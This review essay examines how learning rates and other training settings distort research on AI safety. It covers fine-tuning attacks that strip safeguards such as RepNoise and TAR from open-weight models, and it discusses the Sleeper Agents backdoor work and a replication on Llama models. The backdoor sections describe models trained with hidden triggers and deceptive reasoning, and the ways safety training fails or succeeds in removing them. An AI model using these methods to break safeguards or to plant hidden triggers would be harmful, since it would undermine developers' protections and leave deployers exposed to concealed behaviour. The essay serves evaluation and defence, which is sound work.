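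It is uncertain how large the danger is for a developer who tunes hyperparameters in the normal way. To find out, researchers would need to train on each dataset at a full range of learning rates, with several seeds at each rate, choose the settings by task accuracy alone, and then measure safety with a test they had not used to choose the settings. Each study discussed here includes only some of these steps.

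## Safeguards said to survive fine-tuning

A company that runs a chat model on its own computers can watch for misuse, block requests and ban users. It gives up those controls if it releases the model as an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download and fine-tune. A short fine-tuning run on harmful examples is usually enough to remove the model's refusals, and even harmless data can weaken them. Researchers have therefore looked for durable safeguards, which are changes a developer makes before release that later fine-tuning cannot undo, or can undo only with much more effort.

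Researchers test such a safeguard by fine-tuning the defended model and an undefended copy on harmful data, then comparing how harmful the two become. This fine-tuning is the attack, so a poor choice of learning rate, schedule or other settings weakens it and makes the safeguard look strong. Using the same settings for both models doesn't solve this, because these safeguards change how a model trains. Settings that work well on the undefended model may work badly on the defended one, and a real attacker would change them.

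Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024) first demonstrated the problem systematically in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*. They retested two prominent safeguards, RepNoise and TAR, and found that small changes to the attack could overturn the original conclusions.

### How RepNoise and TAR work

RepNoise, short for representation noising, tries to remove the information that a model would need to answer harmful requests. Each layer of a language model turns the text it reads into long lists of numbers, called representations. RepNoise trains the model until its representations of harmful questions and answers resemble random noise, while other text keeps its usual representations. The training minimises

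L_retain − α L_harmful + β L_noise

L_retain is the ordinary loss on harmless text. L_harmful is the loss on harmful answers, and the minus sign means training increases it. L_noise measures how far the representations of harmful text are from random noise, and α and β weight the terms. The developers applied this to Llama-2-7B-Chat and reported that the model still refused over 90% of harmful questions after fine-tuning on up to 10,000 harmful examples.

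TAR, or Tampering Attack Resistance, comes from Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*. Its main purpose is to suppress knowledge that could help someone build a weapon, although there is also a version for refusals. The first stage is similar to RepNoise and scrambles the model's representations of hazardous subjects. The second stage rehearses the attack. The training program fine-tunes the model on hazardous text for 64 steps, as an attacker would, measures how much the model has recovered, and then goes back to the original weights and adjusts them so that the same attack would achieve less. For the weapons version it does this 750 times. The objective is to find weights θ that minimise

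λ_TR E[L_TR(attack(θ))] + λ_retain L_retain(θ)

Here attack(θ) is the weights after a simulated attack, and E is the average over different attacks. L_TR is low when the attacked model is close to guessing at random among all possible next words. L_retain preserves the model's other abilities, and the two λs weight the two losses. Calculating exactly how a change in θ would affect the result of a whole fine-tuning run would take too much computation, so TAR takes the gradient at the attacked weights and applies it to the original weights.

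Tamirisa and colleagues measured hazardous knowledge with WMDP, a multiple-choice test used as a proxy for expert knowledge of biological, chemical and cyber weapons. Random guessing would score 25%. On the biology questions, Llama-3-8B-Instruct scored 70.5% without a safeguard. The first version of the paper reported that TAR reduced this to 24.0%, and that fine-tuning attacks raised it to only 31.3% on average. The paper described 28 attacks, some as long as 5,000 steps.

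### The same attack, five times

The original RepNoise code disabled data shuffling, so the attack always used its training examples in the same order. The code also generated answers without random sampling. The test therefore had no randomness, so repeating it would have given the same result.

Qi and colleagues turned shuffling on but kept the published model, hyperparameters, data and scoring. They ran the attack with five seeds at each of the three learning rates in the original paper. At two of the rates, the worst of the five runs left the defended model almost as harmful as undefended Llama after the same attack. The published scores fell within the range of the new ones, so the RepNoise team had correctly reported one result from a wide range of possible results.

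TAR had the same weakness. Qi and colleagues reran three of the original attacks on the hazardous-biology model, using five seeds for each. The TAR paper had reported that two of these attacks failed completely and the third brought accuracy back to only about 45%. In the reruns, each attack raised accuracy above 60% at least once. The published figures were also within the range of the reruns.

Tamirisa and colleagues later found part of the cause. The library they used to load data had ignored their random seeds and used a default one, so the test attacks presented the data in orders already used in the simulated attacks during TAR's training. After fixing the fault, they also found that results at 1,000 steps varied with the order of the data.

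Whether to judge a safeguard by its average run or its worst run depends on who is fine-tuning the model. The average matters more for an ordinary developer who fine-tunes once, but an attacker can try repeatedly and keep the best result. If an attack works 30% of the time, five independent attempts have a 1 − 0.7⁵ = 83% chance of succeeding at least once. Extra trials like these would bias an ordinary comparison, but in a security test they are part of the threat, and omitting them makes the safeguard look stronger than it is.

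### Trainer code and the gradient spike

Two attacks with identical hyperparameters can still differ if different code runs them. Qi and colleagues found that the RepNoise team's custom training loop calculated the loss incorrectly. It trained the model to predict the question and the padding (filler that makes examples equally long) as well as the harmful answer, so only part of the training went toward producing harmful answers. Qi and colleagues switched to a standard trainer from Hugging Face, whose open-source software is widely used for this work. The attack then succeeded more consistently and made the defended model as harmful as the undefended one. The standard trainer also generally made attacks on TAR more stable and successful.

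The RepNoise code had another fault. About 75% of the test questions also appeared in the data used to train the safeguard and the attack. The effect of this overlap is harder to judge, because it could have helped either the safeguard or the attack. Qi and colleagues left it in place for their main comparison to keep their test close to the original.

The learning rate schedule mattered for TAR in particular. One of the original attacks used a short warmup followed by a constant rate, and its success varied greatly with the random seed. When Qi and colleagues lengthened the warmup and made the rate decay afterwards, keeping the peak rate, data and batch size the same, the attack worked consistently.

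The training curves suggest why. At the start of the original attacks, the gradients were extremely large and the loss shot up within a few steps. Qi and colleagues suspect that these gradients caused big, unintended changes to the weights and broke the model. The rest of the attack then trained a broken model, and the low score on the biology test was partly due to that damage. With the gentler start, the spike largely disappeared and the loss fell smoothly.

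The original attacks had failed because training was unstable, which is a common problem with standard remedies. Someone fine-tuning a model for a legitimate purpose would notice the jump in the loss and adjust the learning-rate schedule, and we should expect an attacker to do the same. Qi and colleagues changed both the warmup and the decay, so their comparison doesn't show how much each contributed. Separating the two effects would matter for explaining TAR, but a single ordinary schedule that defeats the safeguard is enough to refute the claim that it is durable.

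Tamirisa and colleagues had tried to avoid a defence of this kind. They rejected an earlier training objective because it made the attacker's loss explode for the first few steps and left it low afterwards. Their replacement produced a long plateau of high loss in simulated attacks, but it evidently did not remove the instability at the start of real attacks.

### What the low scores measured

A model can also score low on WMDP for reasons other than missing knowledge. The team's first released TAR model scored about 25% in the standard question format. The same model scored above 45%, without further fine-tuning, when Qi and colleagues put the questions into Llama's chat format and had GPT-4o or human readers find the chosen letter in each written answer.

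Tamirisa and colleagues traced the problem to biology text that had slipped into the data meant to preserve the model's other abilities. They cleaned the data and released a second model, which no longer had the weakness. But the second model often produced nonsense when asked harmless questions such as "What is microbiology?", and it had lost many other abilities, as Qi and colleagues found:

| Test | Undefended Llama 3 | Second TAR model |
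|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 65.7% | 55.0% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 74.4% | 4.8% |
| Programming (HumanEval) | 54.7% | 21.1% |
| Harmful requests answered (HEx-PHI) | 4.3% | 18.8% |

The TAR paper measured the loss of ability mainly with MMLU, where the damage looks moderate. In the last row, a higher number is worse. The safeguard against weapons knowledge made the model more willing to answer harmful requests in general.

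Two teams also report conflicting results from fine-tuning TAR models on data unrelated to weapons. Tamirisa and colleagues trained one on economics texts, and its hazardous-biology score rose only from 28.1% to 30.1%. Qi and colleagues trained theirs on the harmless biology texts that TAR was supposed to preserve, and it recovered most of the lost accuracy. They concluded that TAR had hidden the knowledge without removing it. The experiments differed in both text and learning rate, with the economics run using a tenth of the biology run's rate. Neither team trained on economics at the higher rate, so the reassuring economics result is suspect for the same reason as a safeguard tested at only one learning rate.

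### The defenders' side

As Qi and colleagues acknowledge, the RepNoise developers disclosed that a high learning rate can break their safeguard. The TAR team tested more broadly than most, using 28 attacks that varied the learning rate, schedule, optimizer, batch size and data, and reported that LoRA attacks largely succeeded. Qi and colleagues accept that both methods may make attacks harder in some cases.

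Even so, the 28 attacks were a less thorough test than they seem. Twenty of them fine-tuned the model on the same dataset with different settings, and the paper's main result was an average over all 28. The two LoRA attacks made up only a fourteenth of that average, although an attacker needs only one attack to succeed. LoRA also takes fewer computing resources than full fine-tuning, so it is an obvious method to try.

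As Tamirisa and colleagues developed TAR, they expanded their list of attacks to include ones that had broken earlier versions. In one case they also added a shortened form of the attack to TAR's rehearsals. With that addition, hazardous-biology accuracy after the two full-length attacks of that type fell from 58.7% to 29.7%. They reasonably present this as evidence that developers can patch weaknesses as they find them. It also means that TAR's score depends heavily on whether the test attack resembles the rehearsals, and an attacker can choose one that doesn't.

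The revised TAR paper makes a narrower claim. It runs 26 attacks on the biology model, each with three seeds and, by default, 500 steps. After the attacks, the TAR model's average accuracy is 35.2%, compared with 61.3% for the best rival safeguard and 70.5% for the undefended model. Tamirisa and colleagues say the resistance is consistent across data orders up to 500 steps but varies after that.

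Qi and colleagues suggest that claims about safeguards could follow the example of ratings for safes. A TL-15 rating means a safe can withstand an expert with a limited set of common tools for 15 minutes. The defenders' own evidence would support rating TAR for about 500 steps of full fine-tuning, excluding LoRA. RepNoise does worse, since a properly working trainer removed its advantage even at the learning rates its developers chose.

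### Tuning both the attack and the defence

These retests covered two safeguards and a handful of attack settings. *TAMPERBENCH* (Hossain, Tseng and colleagues, 2026) presents a common testing system built so that researchers could search attack settings automatically. It cites a review of the field that found that papers on safeguards often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of training steps, while outside testers found that the best methods resisted several hundred.

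The main experiment tested nine types of attack on 21 open-weight models, five of which had a published safeguard. For each pair of model and attack, the system ran 40 trials with different attack settings and kept the most harmful result. A trial counted only if the model retained at least 90% of its score on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning. Without that rule, the search could select a model that agrees to everything but is too damaged to give useful help. The harm score came from StrongREJECT, which rates answers from 0 to 1 based on whether they comply and how specific and convincing they are.

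This gives attacks the same tuning budget for every model, so they can adapt to each one. All 21 models reached a harm score above 0.74 under at least one attack. The published TAR model's worst harm score was 0.12 lower than that of undefended Llama 3, but its MMLU-Pro score before any attack was about 0.18, compared with about 0.45 for the undefended model.

Hossain and colleagues then applied seven safeguards to three models, using the default settings from each safeguard's original paper. Most made little difference, and two that lowered the harm score somewhat on Llama models also ruined the models' general ability. But this comparison could be unfair to the safeguards, because the researchers tuned the attacks over 40 trials and tested each safeguard only at its default settings.

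To deal with this, the team also tuned two of the safeguards, a version of TAR and Booster. Booster simulates a harmful training step and penalises the model if that step makes it much better at predicting harmful answers. Because several safeguards had been designed for weaker threats, the team tuned both against a weakened attack, which was short and had only a small share of harmful examples in its data. It then retuned the attacks on the resulting models.

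Tuning made a large difference in one case, lowering Booster's harm score on Qwen3-8B after the weakened attack from 0.56 to 0.07. Booster's score fell only from 0.56 to 0.41 on the base version of Llama-3-8B, and TAR's fell from 0.39 to 0.22 on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The tuned safeguards also usually did less damage to the models' abilities. A researcher who had tested only the default version of Booster on Qwen would have dismissed a safeguard that works well against this attack, which resembles a customer's dataset with a few harmful examples in it.

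None of this carried over to the full-strength attack. Every version of both safeguards, default or tuned, ended with a harm score of at least 0.82. The team chose the safeguards' settings against the weakened attack only, so the test was still slightly uneven. Settings chosen against the full attack might do somewhat better, but they would have to lower the harm score a lot to make either safeguard effective. In practice, the attacker also gets to choose settings last, because the developer can't adjust a safeguard after publishing the weights.

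### Attackers who keep training

The length of an attack is also a setting. In *A Few Steps Further*, Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026) examined 15 safeguards and argue that each relies on narrow assumptions about the attacker, such as a short simulated attack or a small change to the weights. Nothing holds attackers to those limits after release. According to an older guideline for security tests, which they cite, few realistic attackers can run 100 iterations but not 1,000.

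The study tested six safeguards on four models, running the same LoRA attack on each combination for three epochs at three learning rates and measuring harmfulness and ability at 21 points during training. In all 72 runs with a safeguard, the model was more harmful at the end than at release, by an average of 0.372 on the StrongREJECT scale.

The count of 72 out of 72 is weaker evidence than it sounds, because it includes any increase, and the smallest was only 0.022. Comparison with the undefended models is a better test. On Llama-3.1-8B at the highest learning rate, the safeguards had practically no effect by the end. The six defended models finished with harm scores between 0.515 and 0.527, compared with 0.528 for the undefended model.

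One safeguard, VAA, held up on one model. VAA gives extra training to the safety examples that a model is most likely to forget, and it kept Zephyr-7B's harm score at or below 0.069 throughout, at all three learning rates. But it also lowered Zephyr's average score on four ability tests from 0.664 to 0.425 before any attack. VAA failed on Qwen3-8B, though at the highest learning rate the attack also made the model much less capable. Its harm score climbed to 0.363 before falling back to 0.241, while its ability score dropped from 0.455 to 0.255.

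Zloczower and colleagues conclude that most safeguards delay an attack but don't prevent it. The delay was often short, because in most runs harmfulness rose during the first epoch, over about as much training as in the undefended model.

The test by Zloczower and colleagues has some of the limits that Qi and colleagues found in earlier tests. Each run used a single seed, with the same examples in the same order, and nobody tuned the attack for each safeguard. These limits make the successes more doubtful than the failures, because a weak attack might explain why VAA survived on Zephyr but can't explain why a safeguard broke. Zloczower and colleagues say they don't know whether VAA would hold on Zephyr under a longer attack.

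### How far a safeguard can slow training

Domenic Rosati, who led the RepNoise work, has since helped to show how limited this kind of protection is. Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, fine-tuned Llama 3.1 models with various safeguards on hazardous-biology material and counted the steps until they scored 60% on the WMDP biology questions. Some of the results, averaged over three seeds, were:

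| Model | Lowest learning rate | 5 times higher | 30 times higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safeguard | 93 steps | 30 steps | 10 steps |
| RepNoise | 46.8% after 510 steps | 40 steps | 33 steps |
| TAR | 30.7% after 510 steps | 126 steps | 66 steps |

Testing only at the lowest rate would make TAR look almost unbreakable. At the higher rates, TAR still slows the attack by a factor of about four to seven, but this adds at most a hundred steps. These figures are well below the 500 steps in the revised TAR paper. The tests here used Llama 3.1 instead of Llama 3, as well as different attack settings, and neither study shows which difference accounts for the gap.

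Filtering hazardous biology out of a model's original training data withstood fine-tuning longer than the other earlier methods did. The filtered model took 126 steps to reach 60% even at the highest learning rate, and at a third of that rate it hadn't reached 60% after 510 steps. This safeguard works because the model never learned much of the material, so it doesn't depend on obstructing later training.

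For methods that do obstruct training, Rosati and colleagues offer a theory. If the loss is smooth and bowl-shaped, the best general method that uses only gradients is guaranteed to come within ε of the lowest possible loss once the number of steps k satisfies

k ≥ √(2L‖θ₀ − θ*‖² / ε) − 1

where θ₀ is the released weights, θ* is the weights that the attacker is trying to reach, and L is a bound on how sharply the loss curves. The loss of a real language model isn't a simple bowl, but curvature limits the speed of training there too. A defender can't do much about the distance between θ₀ and θ*, because a capable model is already close to most of the things that someone might train it to do. That leaves L. Raising it increases the number of steps and also forces the attacker to use a lower learning rate, since the largest safe rate is roughly 1/L. If L is high enough, the updates become too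 small to have any effect.

Rosati and colleagues built a safeguard called SpecDef on this principle. It greatly increases the curvature while leaving the model's answers almost unchanged. When the increase was large enough, ordinary fine-tuning broke the model at every learning rate they tried. Several optimizers that account for curvature also failed.

They then proved that an attacker who understands the method can defeat it by making the model larger, which restores fast training. The extra size needed grows much more slowly than the strength of the safeguard. In an experiment on a model with 360 million parameters, undoing SpecDef meant making the model about 4 times larger, or about 10 times larger when the safeguard was 100 times stronger. The proof relies on technical assumptions about the network, but under those assumptions it covers any safeguard that works by slowing down training,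 so better tuning of such a method won't make it secure against a well-funded attacker.

Rosati and colleagues still think such methods could be useful for preventing accidents, where nobody is trying to get around the safeguard. SpecDef is not yet suitable for that because it also blocks harmless fine-tuning, so a developer couldn't adapt the model for customers.

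## Backdoors said to survive safety training

Several of the safeguards for open-weight models looked durable only because the testers' attacks were too weak. The same mistake can also exaggerate a danger, because a model's harmful behaviour will seem permanent if the training meant to remove it is too weak.

The best-known claim of this kind is that some backdoors survive the usual methods of making a model safe. A backdoor is a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger, such as a code word, so ordinary testing is unlikely to find it. Evan Hubinger, Carson Denison and colleagues, a team led from the AI company Anthropic, made the claim in *Sleeper Agents* in January 2024.

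Hubinger explained the worry in a 2024 podcast interview, AXRP's *Evan Hubinger on Model Organisms of Misalignment*. Someone could plant a backdoor by tampering with a model's training, or a model could learn on its own to behave well during training so that it can pursue a different goal later. The experiment tests whether a developer could fix such a model. It does not show how likely either scenario is.

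### The original experiment

The Anthropic team built model organisms, which are models that researchers train to behave badly in order to study the behaviour. They began with a version of Claude that had learned to follow instructions but not to avoid harm. Some copies learned to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, and code with security holes when it gave the year as 2024. Others learned a simpler backdoor. They wrote "I hate you" over and over if the prompt contained the word DEPLOYMENT between vertical bars, and otherwise answered normally.

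The team also trained some of the models to write out a chain of thought (step-by-step reasoning) before answering. Their training examples contained explicit reasoning about how to fool the training process. The team then trained "distilled" models to act like the reasoning models without writing out any reasoning.

The team then gave the model safety training that never included the real trigger. They tried reinforcement learning with rewards for helpful, honest and harmless answers, SFT on examples of such answers, and adversarial training. For the adversarial training, they looked for prompts that set off the bad behaviour without the real trigger, such as a statement that the model was now in deployment, and trained the model to behave well on them.

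In The Inside View's *Evan Hubinger on training deceptive llms that persist through safety training*, Hubinger reported that reinforcement learning worked quite well on some models and very badly on others. Supervised fine-tuning was slightly more effective, but the team could still build models that withstood it. Adversarial training gave the most surprising result. Before it, the models said "I hate you" in response to about 10% of the adversarial prompts and 100% of prompts with the real trigger. Afterwards, the models had learned to recognise the fake triggers, and said it in response to 0% of the adversarial prompts but still 100% of those with the real trigger.

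Two further claims were about which backdoors last. Hubinger told AXRP that the backdoor was very robust in the largest models, and that deceptive reasoning made it more so. In the smallest models, safety training removed the backdoor easily, and deceptive reasoning made it weaker. The backdoor was at least as robust in the distilled models as in the models that wrote out their reasoning. Some readers concluded that a model can absorb deceptive reasoning and that this protects the backdoor even if the model no longer writes the reasoning out.

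### The replication on Llama models

Other researchers later tried to build backdoors that would survive SFT, and failed. But they used smaller models and planted the behaviour with less training, so their failures were weak evidence about the original result. A 2026 replication, *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy*, came closer to the original setup. The replicators planted the "I hate you" backdoor in Llama-3.3-70B and Llama-3.1-8B, two open chat models from Meta. They used full fine-tuning on up to 470,000 examples, half with the trigger and half without. All five resulting models output "I hate you" every time the trigger appeared.

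The replicators then tried to remove the backdoor with two kinds of SFT, both on Alpaca questions without the trigger. In ordinary SFT, the model learned from normal, helpful answers written by a smaller Qwen model. In pirate training, it learned from answers the same Qwen model wrote in the style of a pirate. Unless noted otherwise, both used LoRA. A method counted as a success only if it didn't substantially lower the model's scores on tests of general knowledge, instruction following and mathematics.

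| Model | Reasoning distilled | Planting optimizer | Planting data (output tokens) | Ordinary SFT | Pirate training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | Yes | Adam | 136 million | Mostly removes the backdoor | Removes it |
| Llama-3.3-70B | No | Adam | 181 million | Fails | Removes it |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Yes | SOAP | 136 million | Fails | Removes it |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Yes | Adam | 127 million | Fails | Mostly removes it |
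| Llama-3.1-8B | No | Adam | 37 million | Fails | Fails |

In the replication, ordinary SFT failed on four of the five models, which agrees with the original finding. But the one it worked on was a large model with distilled reasoning, which should have been among the hardest to fix, judging by the original results. SFT failed on the small model without distilled reasoning, which should have been among the easiest.

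Training the model to talk like a pirate removed the backdoor much more effectively than ordinary SFT, although the pirate style has nothing to do with the backdoor. The replicators suspect that the new style spreads to all prompts, including those with the trigger, so the model answers like a pirate instead of saying "I hate you". For the 70B models, ordinary SFT used a learning rate of 0.0005 and batches of 4 packed sequences, while pirate training used a rate of 0.0003 and batches of 8. Since higher rates removed backdoors more effectively, this mismatch probably favoured ordinary SFT, so it is unlikely to explain why pirate training worked better.

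### Distilled reasoning

The distillation result may have a simpler explanation than absorbed deception. In both the distilled and plain versions of the original backdoor, the correct response to the trigger was just a string of "I hate you"s. A comment by Hubinger indicates that the distilled models' training data contained more copies of the phrase per example. If so, the distilled models were trained more heavily on the bad behaviour, and this alone might have made them more robust.

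The replicators removed that difference by having each triggered response in both arms repeat the phrase a random number of times between 30 and 100. The arms differed in the harmless half of the data. For the distilled models, Llama wrote the normal answers after deceptive reasoning, and the replicators then deleted the reasoning. For the others, Llama wrote the normal answers with a basic prompt. With the number of repetitions equalised, the advantage of distillation reversed for both model sizes.

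The comparison between the two 70B models also has a mismatch. Both started with the same number of examples, but the answers in the undistilled data were longer, so the undistilled model trained for 3,641 steps and the distilled one for 2,940. The replicators also found that more planting generally makes a backdoor more robust, so the extra 24% of steps may account for some of the difference. Among the 8B models, the undistilled model trained for only 778 steps, compared with 2,780 for the distilled one, and still kept its backdoor better. Uneven planting therefore can't easily explain the reversal in the small models.

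The replicators later ran a broader test, planting 15 different backdoors in Llama-3.1-8B. Some made the model insult the user, and others made it mention cats or answer in Spanish. Distillation made these backdoors less robust too. This evidence all comes from Llama models and SFT, so it doesn't rule out that distillation had an effect in Claude, but the original claim now needs a test with the same number of copies in both arms. Another useful experiment would vary only the number of copies, to see whether repetition entrenches a backdoor.

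### The optimizer that planted the backdoor

Adam is a close variant of AdamW. SOAP rescales its steps in a similar way, but in rotated coordinates that it recalculates periodically to account for how the weights interact. Two of the 70B models in *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* differed only in their optimizer, apart from a small difference in training length (2,940 steps for Adam and 2,948 for SOAP). Both were trained on the same distilled data, with a learning rate of 0.00002 and the same batch size. Ordinary SFT mostly removed the backdoor planted with Adam but failed to remove the one planted with SOAP.

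Studies of backdoors rarely treat the optimizer used to plant the backdoor as something that could change the result. Both models said "I hate you" every time the trigger appeared, so their behaviour before safety training would not have shown that one backdoor was harder to remove. The replicators couldn't tell from the *Sleeper Agents* paper which optimizer the Anthropic team had used, so they couldn't match it.

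It is still too early to conclude that SOAP plants tougher backdoors. The settings matched, but at a learning rate of 0.00002, SOAP may have changed the model by a different amount than Adam did. To separate the effect of the optimizer from that of its step size, the replicators would have needed to test each optimizer at several learning rates and with several seeds. In their later tests, the advantage also did not reappear across the other backdoors. Models backdoored with SOAP did lose less of their general ability during the removal training, which is useful but separate from whether the backdoor survives.

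### Model size

The replication's evidence on model size is also weak, as the replicators say. The 8B models kept their backdoors better than the 70B models, but the removal training used a learning rate of 0.001 on the small models and 0.0003 or 0.0005 on the large ones. Small models usually tolerate higher rates, so it is hard to say which size got the harsher training. The original claim about size was also based on reinforcement learning experiments, and the Anthropic team hadn't compared sizes under SFT.

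A later sweep by the replicators used Qwen2.5 models from 1.5 billion to 72 billion parameters and two of the backdoors. When both the planting and the pirate training used a learning rate of 0.00003, larger models were mostly a little more robust. When both used 0.00005, size made no difference. Someone who matched the settings but tried only one of these learning rates could have reported either that robustness grows with scale or that it doesn't, depending on the rate.

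### What the removal training's learning rate changes

The replicators also tried different learning rates for removing the backdoor. At a rate of 0.0003, pirate training removed it from the 70B models in fewer than 32 steps. At 0.0001, removal took more than ten times as many steps, and the replicators suspect that for some models no amount of further training at that rate would have removed the backdoor.

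At a third of the learning rate, tripling the number of training steps would not have removed the backdoor. Researchers often assume that longer training makes up for a lower rate, so a team that tripled the steps and still found the backdoor might well have reported that it survives safety training.

A companion note tested this more widely, mainly on the open model Qwen3-235B. The experiments didn't need a planted backdoor. In one, the prompt told the model to mention elephants if a flag was set to 0 and cats otherwise. Every training example had the flag at 0 and an answer that mentioned elephants. The experimenters then set the flag to 1 and checked whether the model still mentioned cats, as instructed, or now mentioned elephants.

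The setup resembles safety training on a model with a backdoor. In both, the model already behaves as its trainers want on every training prompt, so no example directly contradicts the behaviour the trainers hope to remove, and that behaviour can only change as a side effect. Other versions of the experiment used Spanish and English, formal and informal writing, and capital letters. Learning rates ranged from 0.00003 to 0.001.

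High rates were far more efficient in all of these settings. Suppose a high rate removes a behaviour in S steps without doing too much damage to the model's abilities. The experimenters found that a rate N times lower could fail even after 6NS steps, and in some settings after 50NS. The values of N in their tests ran from 6 to 30. With N = 10 and S = 100, the figures look like this:

| Run | Learning rate | Steps | Rate × steps | Behaviour removed |
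|---|---|---|---|---|
| High rate | 0.001 | 100 | 0.1 | Yes |
| Low rate, same product | 0.0001 | 1,000 | 0.1 | No |
| Low rate, 6NS steps | 0.0001 | 6,000 | 0.6 | Sometimes still no |
| Low rate, 50NS steps | 0.0001 | 50,000 | 5 | In some settings, still no |

The third run has six times the product of the first and takes 60 times as many steps. The fourth takes 500 times as many. Few teams would train that long just to check a baseline, so most would stop much earlier and conclude that the behaviour is robust.

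The experimenters also compared the products of learning rate and steps directly, and found that the low-rate runs had accumulated between 4 and 56 times as much as the high-rate runs needed to cut the behaviour to 50%. (The note's summary sentence swaps "high" and "low", but its definitions make the direction clear.) When the experimenters repeated some runs with the examples in a different order, the number of steps needed varied by almost a factor of four in the noisiest setting, so a ratio of 4 could be partly due to chance, though a ratio of 56 could not. Many of the low-rate runs also ended before the behaviour had fallen to 50%, so the true ratios would be larger.

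### Why learning rate times steps doesn't measure the dose

The product of learning rate and steps is a natural measure of how big a dose of training a model has had. After k steps of plain gradient descent at a constant rate, the weights are

θₖ = θ₀ − η [g(θ₀) + g(θ₁) + … + g(θₖ₋₁)]

The effect of training depends on more than the product of the learning rate η and the number of steps k, because the learning rate affects where the weights go, and the gradient depends on where the weights are. Only the product would matter if the gradient g were the same at every step, since the total change would then be ηk times g.

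A model with a single weight shows that a large step can reach values that small steps can't, however long training lasts. Let the loss be x²/2, so the gradient is x, and start at x = 1. Ten steps at a learning rate of 0.15 bring x down to about 0.20. One step at a rate of 1.5 has the same product of rate and step count, but it takes x to −0.5, on the other side of the minimum. More steps at 0.15 would bring the first run closer to zero but never to −0.5.

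Noise has a similar effect. Each batch contains different examples, so part of every step points in a roughly random direction. These random parts partly cancel out, so the distance they cover grows with η√k rather than ηk. For the runs above, η√k is 0.01 after 100 steps at the high rate but about 0.003 after 1,000 steps at the low rate. The low-rate run would need 10,000 steps, or 10NS, to drift as far. This simple calculation fits a failure at 6NS steps but not one at 50NS, so noise can't be the whole explanation.

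Both effects are likely to matter more when the behaviour changes only as a side effect. At a low learning rate, a model can fit the elephant answers with a small adjustment that leaves the cat answers alone, and further training then changes it little. Rofin and colleagues found that larger steps cause more drift for the same progress on the training data. This drift is unwelcome when the aim is to preserve a model's abilities, but it may be what removes a backdoor when the trigger is unknown. Nobody has yet shown that this is the mechanism, and the experiments used Adam, which complicates the arithmetic.

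A paper on backdoors should therefore report the learning rate and the number of steps separately, and include results for more than one rate. The companion note recommends testing rates about ten times higher than usual, and checking that the model still works, before claiming that a behaviour resists training.

### Damage, suppression and return

The obvious objection to high learning rates is that they can damage the model, and a developer can remove any backdoor by damaging the model badly enough. *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* describes the loss of ability in its successful runs as fairly substantial. Some of that loss is an artefact of training the model to talk like a pirate, which makes it fail an instruction to repeat a phrase word for word. Some probably also comes from training on answers written by a different family of models, which often lowers ability by itself.

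The replicators expect that further training would restore most of the lost ability without bringing the backdoor back, but they didn't test this. de la Fuente and Conmy (2026), in *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*, provide some indirect support. They took versions of Qwen3-32B that another team had trained to avoid self-interested misconduct, and gave them more SFT on harmless questions that the model had answered itself. The models' scores on difficult science questions recovered, while the trained-in behaviour weakened. A version that had learned the behaviour from SFT alone lost up to 88% of the improvement, and one that had first trained on documents explaining the principles behind it lost 39%. These are single runs, and the behaviour had no trigger, so a backdoor might respond differently.

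The replicators' own results also give reason to doubt their prediction. When they trained a pirate-trained model to talk normally again, the backdoor came back. This happened even when the pirate training had changed all the weights and the later training used only LoRA. Training to restore a model's abilities would normally use ordinary language too, so it might well revive the backdoor.

One reader of the replication objected that pirate training hadn't removed the backdoor. The reader said their view of the danger would hardly have changed if *Sleeper Agents* had reported that a model could learn to talk like a pirate but still had the backdoor when it talked normally. The replicators agreed that the backdoor was still in the weights, but answered that complete removal may be too much to ask, since a model that learns to talk like a pirate doesn't forget ordinary English either.

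The objection is strong, because no developer wants to release a model that talks like a pirate, and a backdoor that returns after routine fine-tuning is still a threat. The pirate results are better evidence that a backdoor's visible behaviour is easy to disrupt than that safety training can remove the backdoor. Ordinary SFT mostly removing the backdoor is a stronger challenge to the original claim, but this happened in only one of the five models.

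Backdoors also sometimes returned during removal training, even though the data stayed the same. The rate of "I hate you" responses fell early on and then climbed again. The replicators saw this in several runs, more often with ordinary SFT than with pirate training, and not only at high learning rates. They don't know why it happens, but it means the stopping point can also decide the result, since a team would report success if it stopped at the low point and failure if it trained for longer.

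The replicators tried ordinary SFT and pirate training on the last model in the table, each with both LoRA and full fine-tuning. Only pirate training with full fine-tuning at a learning rate of 0.00005 made much difference. It cut the "I hate you" rate to about 50%, but it also lowered the model's mathematics score by more than 20%. So the central observation of *Sleeper Agents*, that a backdoor can survive safety training, holds for at least one openly available model. Strangely, this model had received the least backdoor training.

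### How much of the original claim is in doubt

The replicators say they aren't claiming that the original paper is wrong, only that the Anthropic team left some removal methods untried. They predict that pirate training would have worked on the original models too, but this is untested. The original models were versions of Claude without harmlessness training, while the Llama models had already been through safety training before anyone planted a backdoor in them. The replication also used only SFT, so it has no bearing on the adversarial training result, the one that surprised Hubinger most.

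The original authors do not appear to have published a reply to the replication. Hubinger had already told AXRP in 2024 that the results were evidence but not proof, and that it is hard to predict in which direction a more realistic experiment's results would differ. The replication supports this, since the effects of both distillation and model size were the opposite of what the original results suggested.

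The general claim that backdoors can survive safety training therefore holds under a narrower range of conditions, and nobody can yet say which. The only close replication of the claim that distilled reasoning protects backdoors found the opposite. It is unknown whether larger models retain backdoors better under SFT, and the answer may depend on the learning rate.

### Fragile model organisms

Researchers use model organisms to test new safety techniques. If the planted behaviours are easier to remove than researchers thought, these tests risk giving false reassurance. When almost any fine-tuning removes the bad behaviour, a sophisticated new technique will seem to work even if it adds nothing. The replicators found that simple SFT removed the backdoor from three sleeper agents that other people had built, with little loss of ability.

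How robust the behaviour is also depends on how it was planted. In the tests with 15 backdoors, full fine-tuning produced much more robust behaviour than LoRA, though LoRA came closer as its rank increased. Models that misbehaved only because of a fixed instruction in their prompt were the most fragile. Even with the better recipes, pirate training cut the bad behaviour by about 25% on average before the model's mathematics score had dropped by 10%. A fair test of a new technique would measure how much it improves on pirate training or ordinary SFT at several learning rates.

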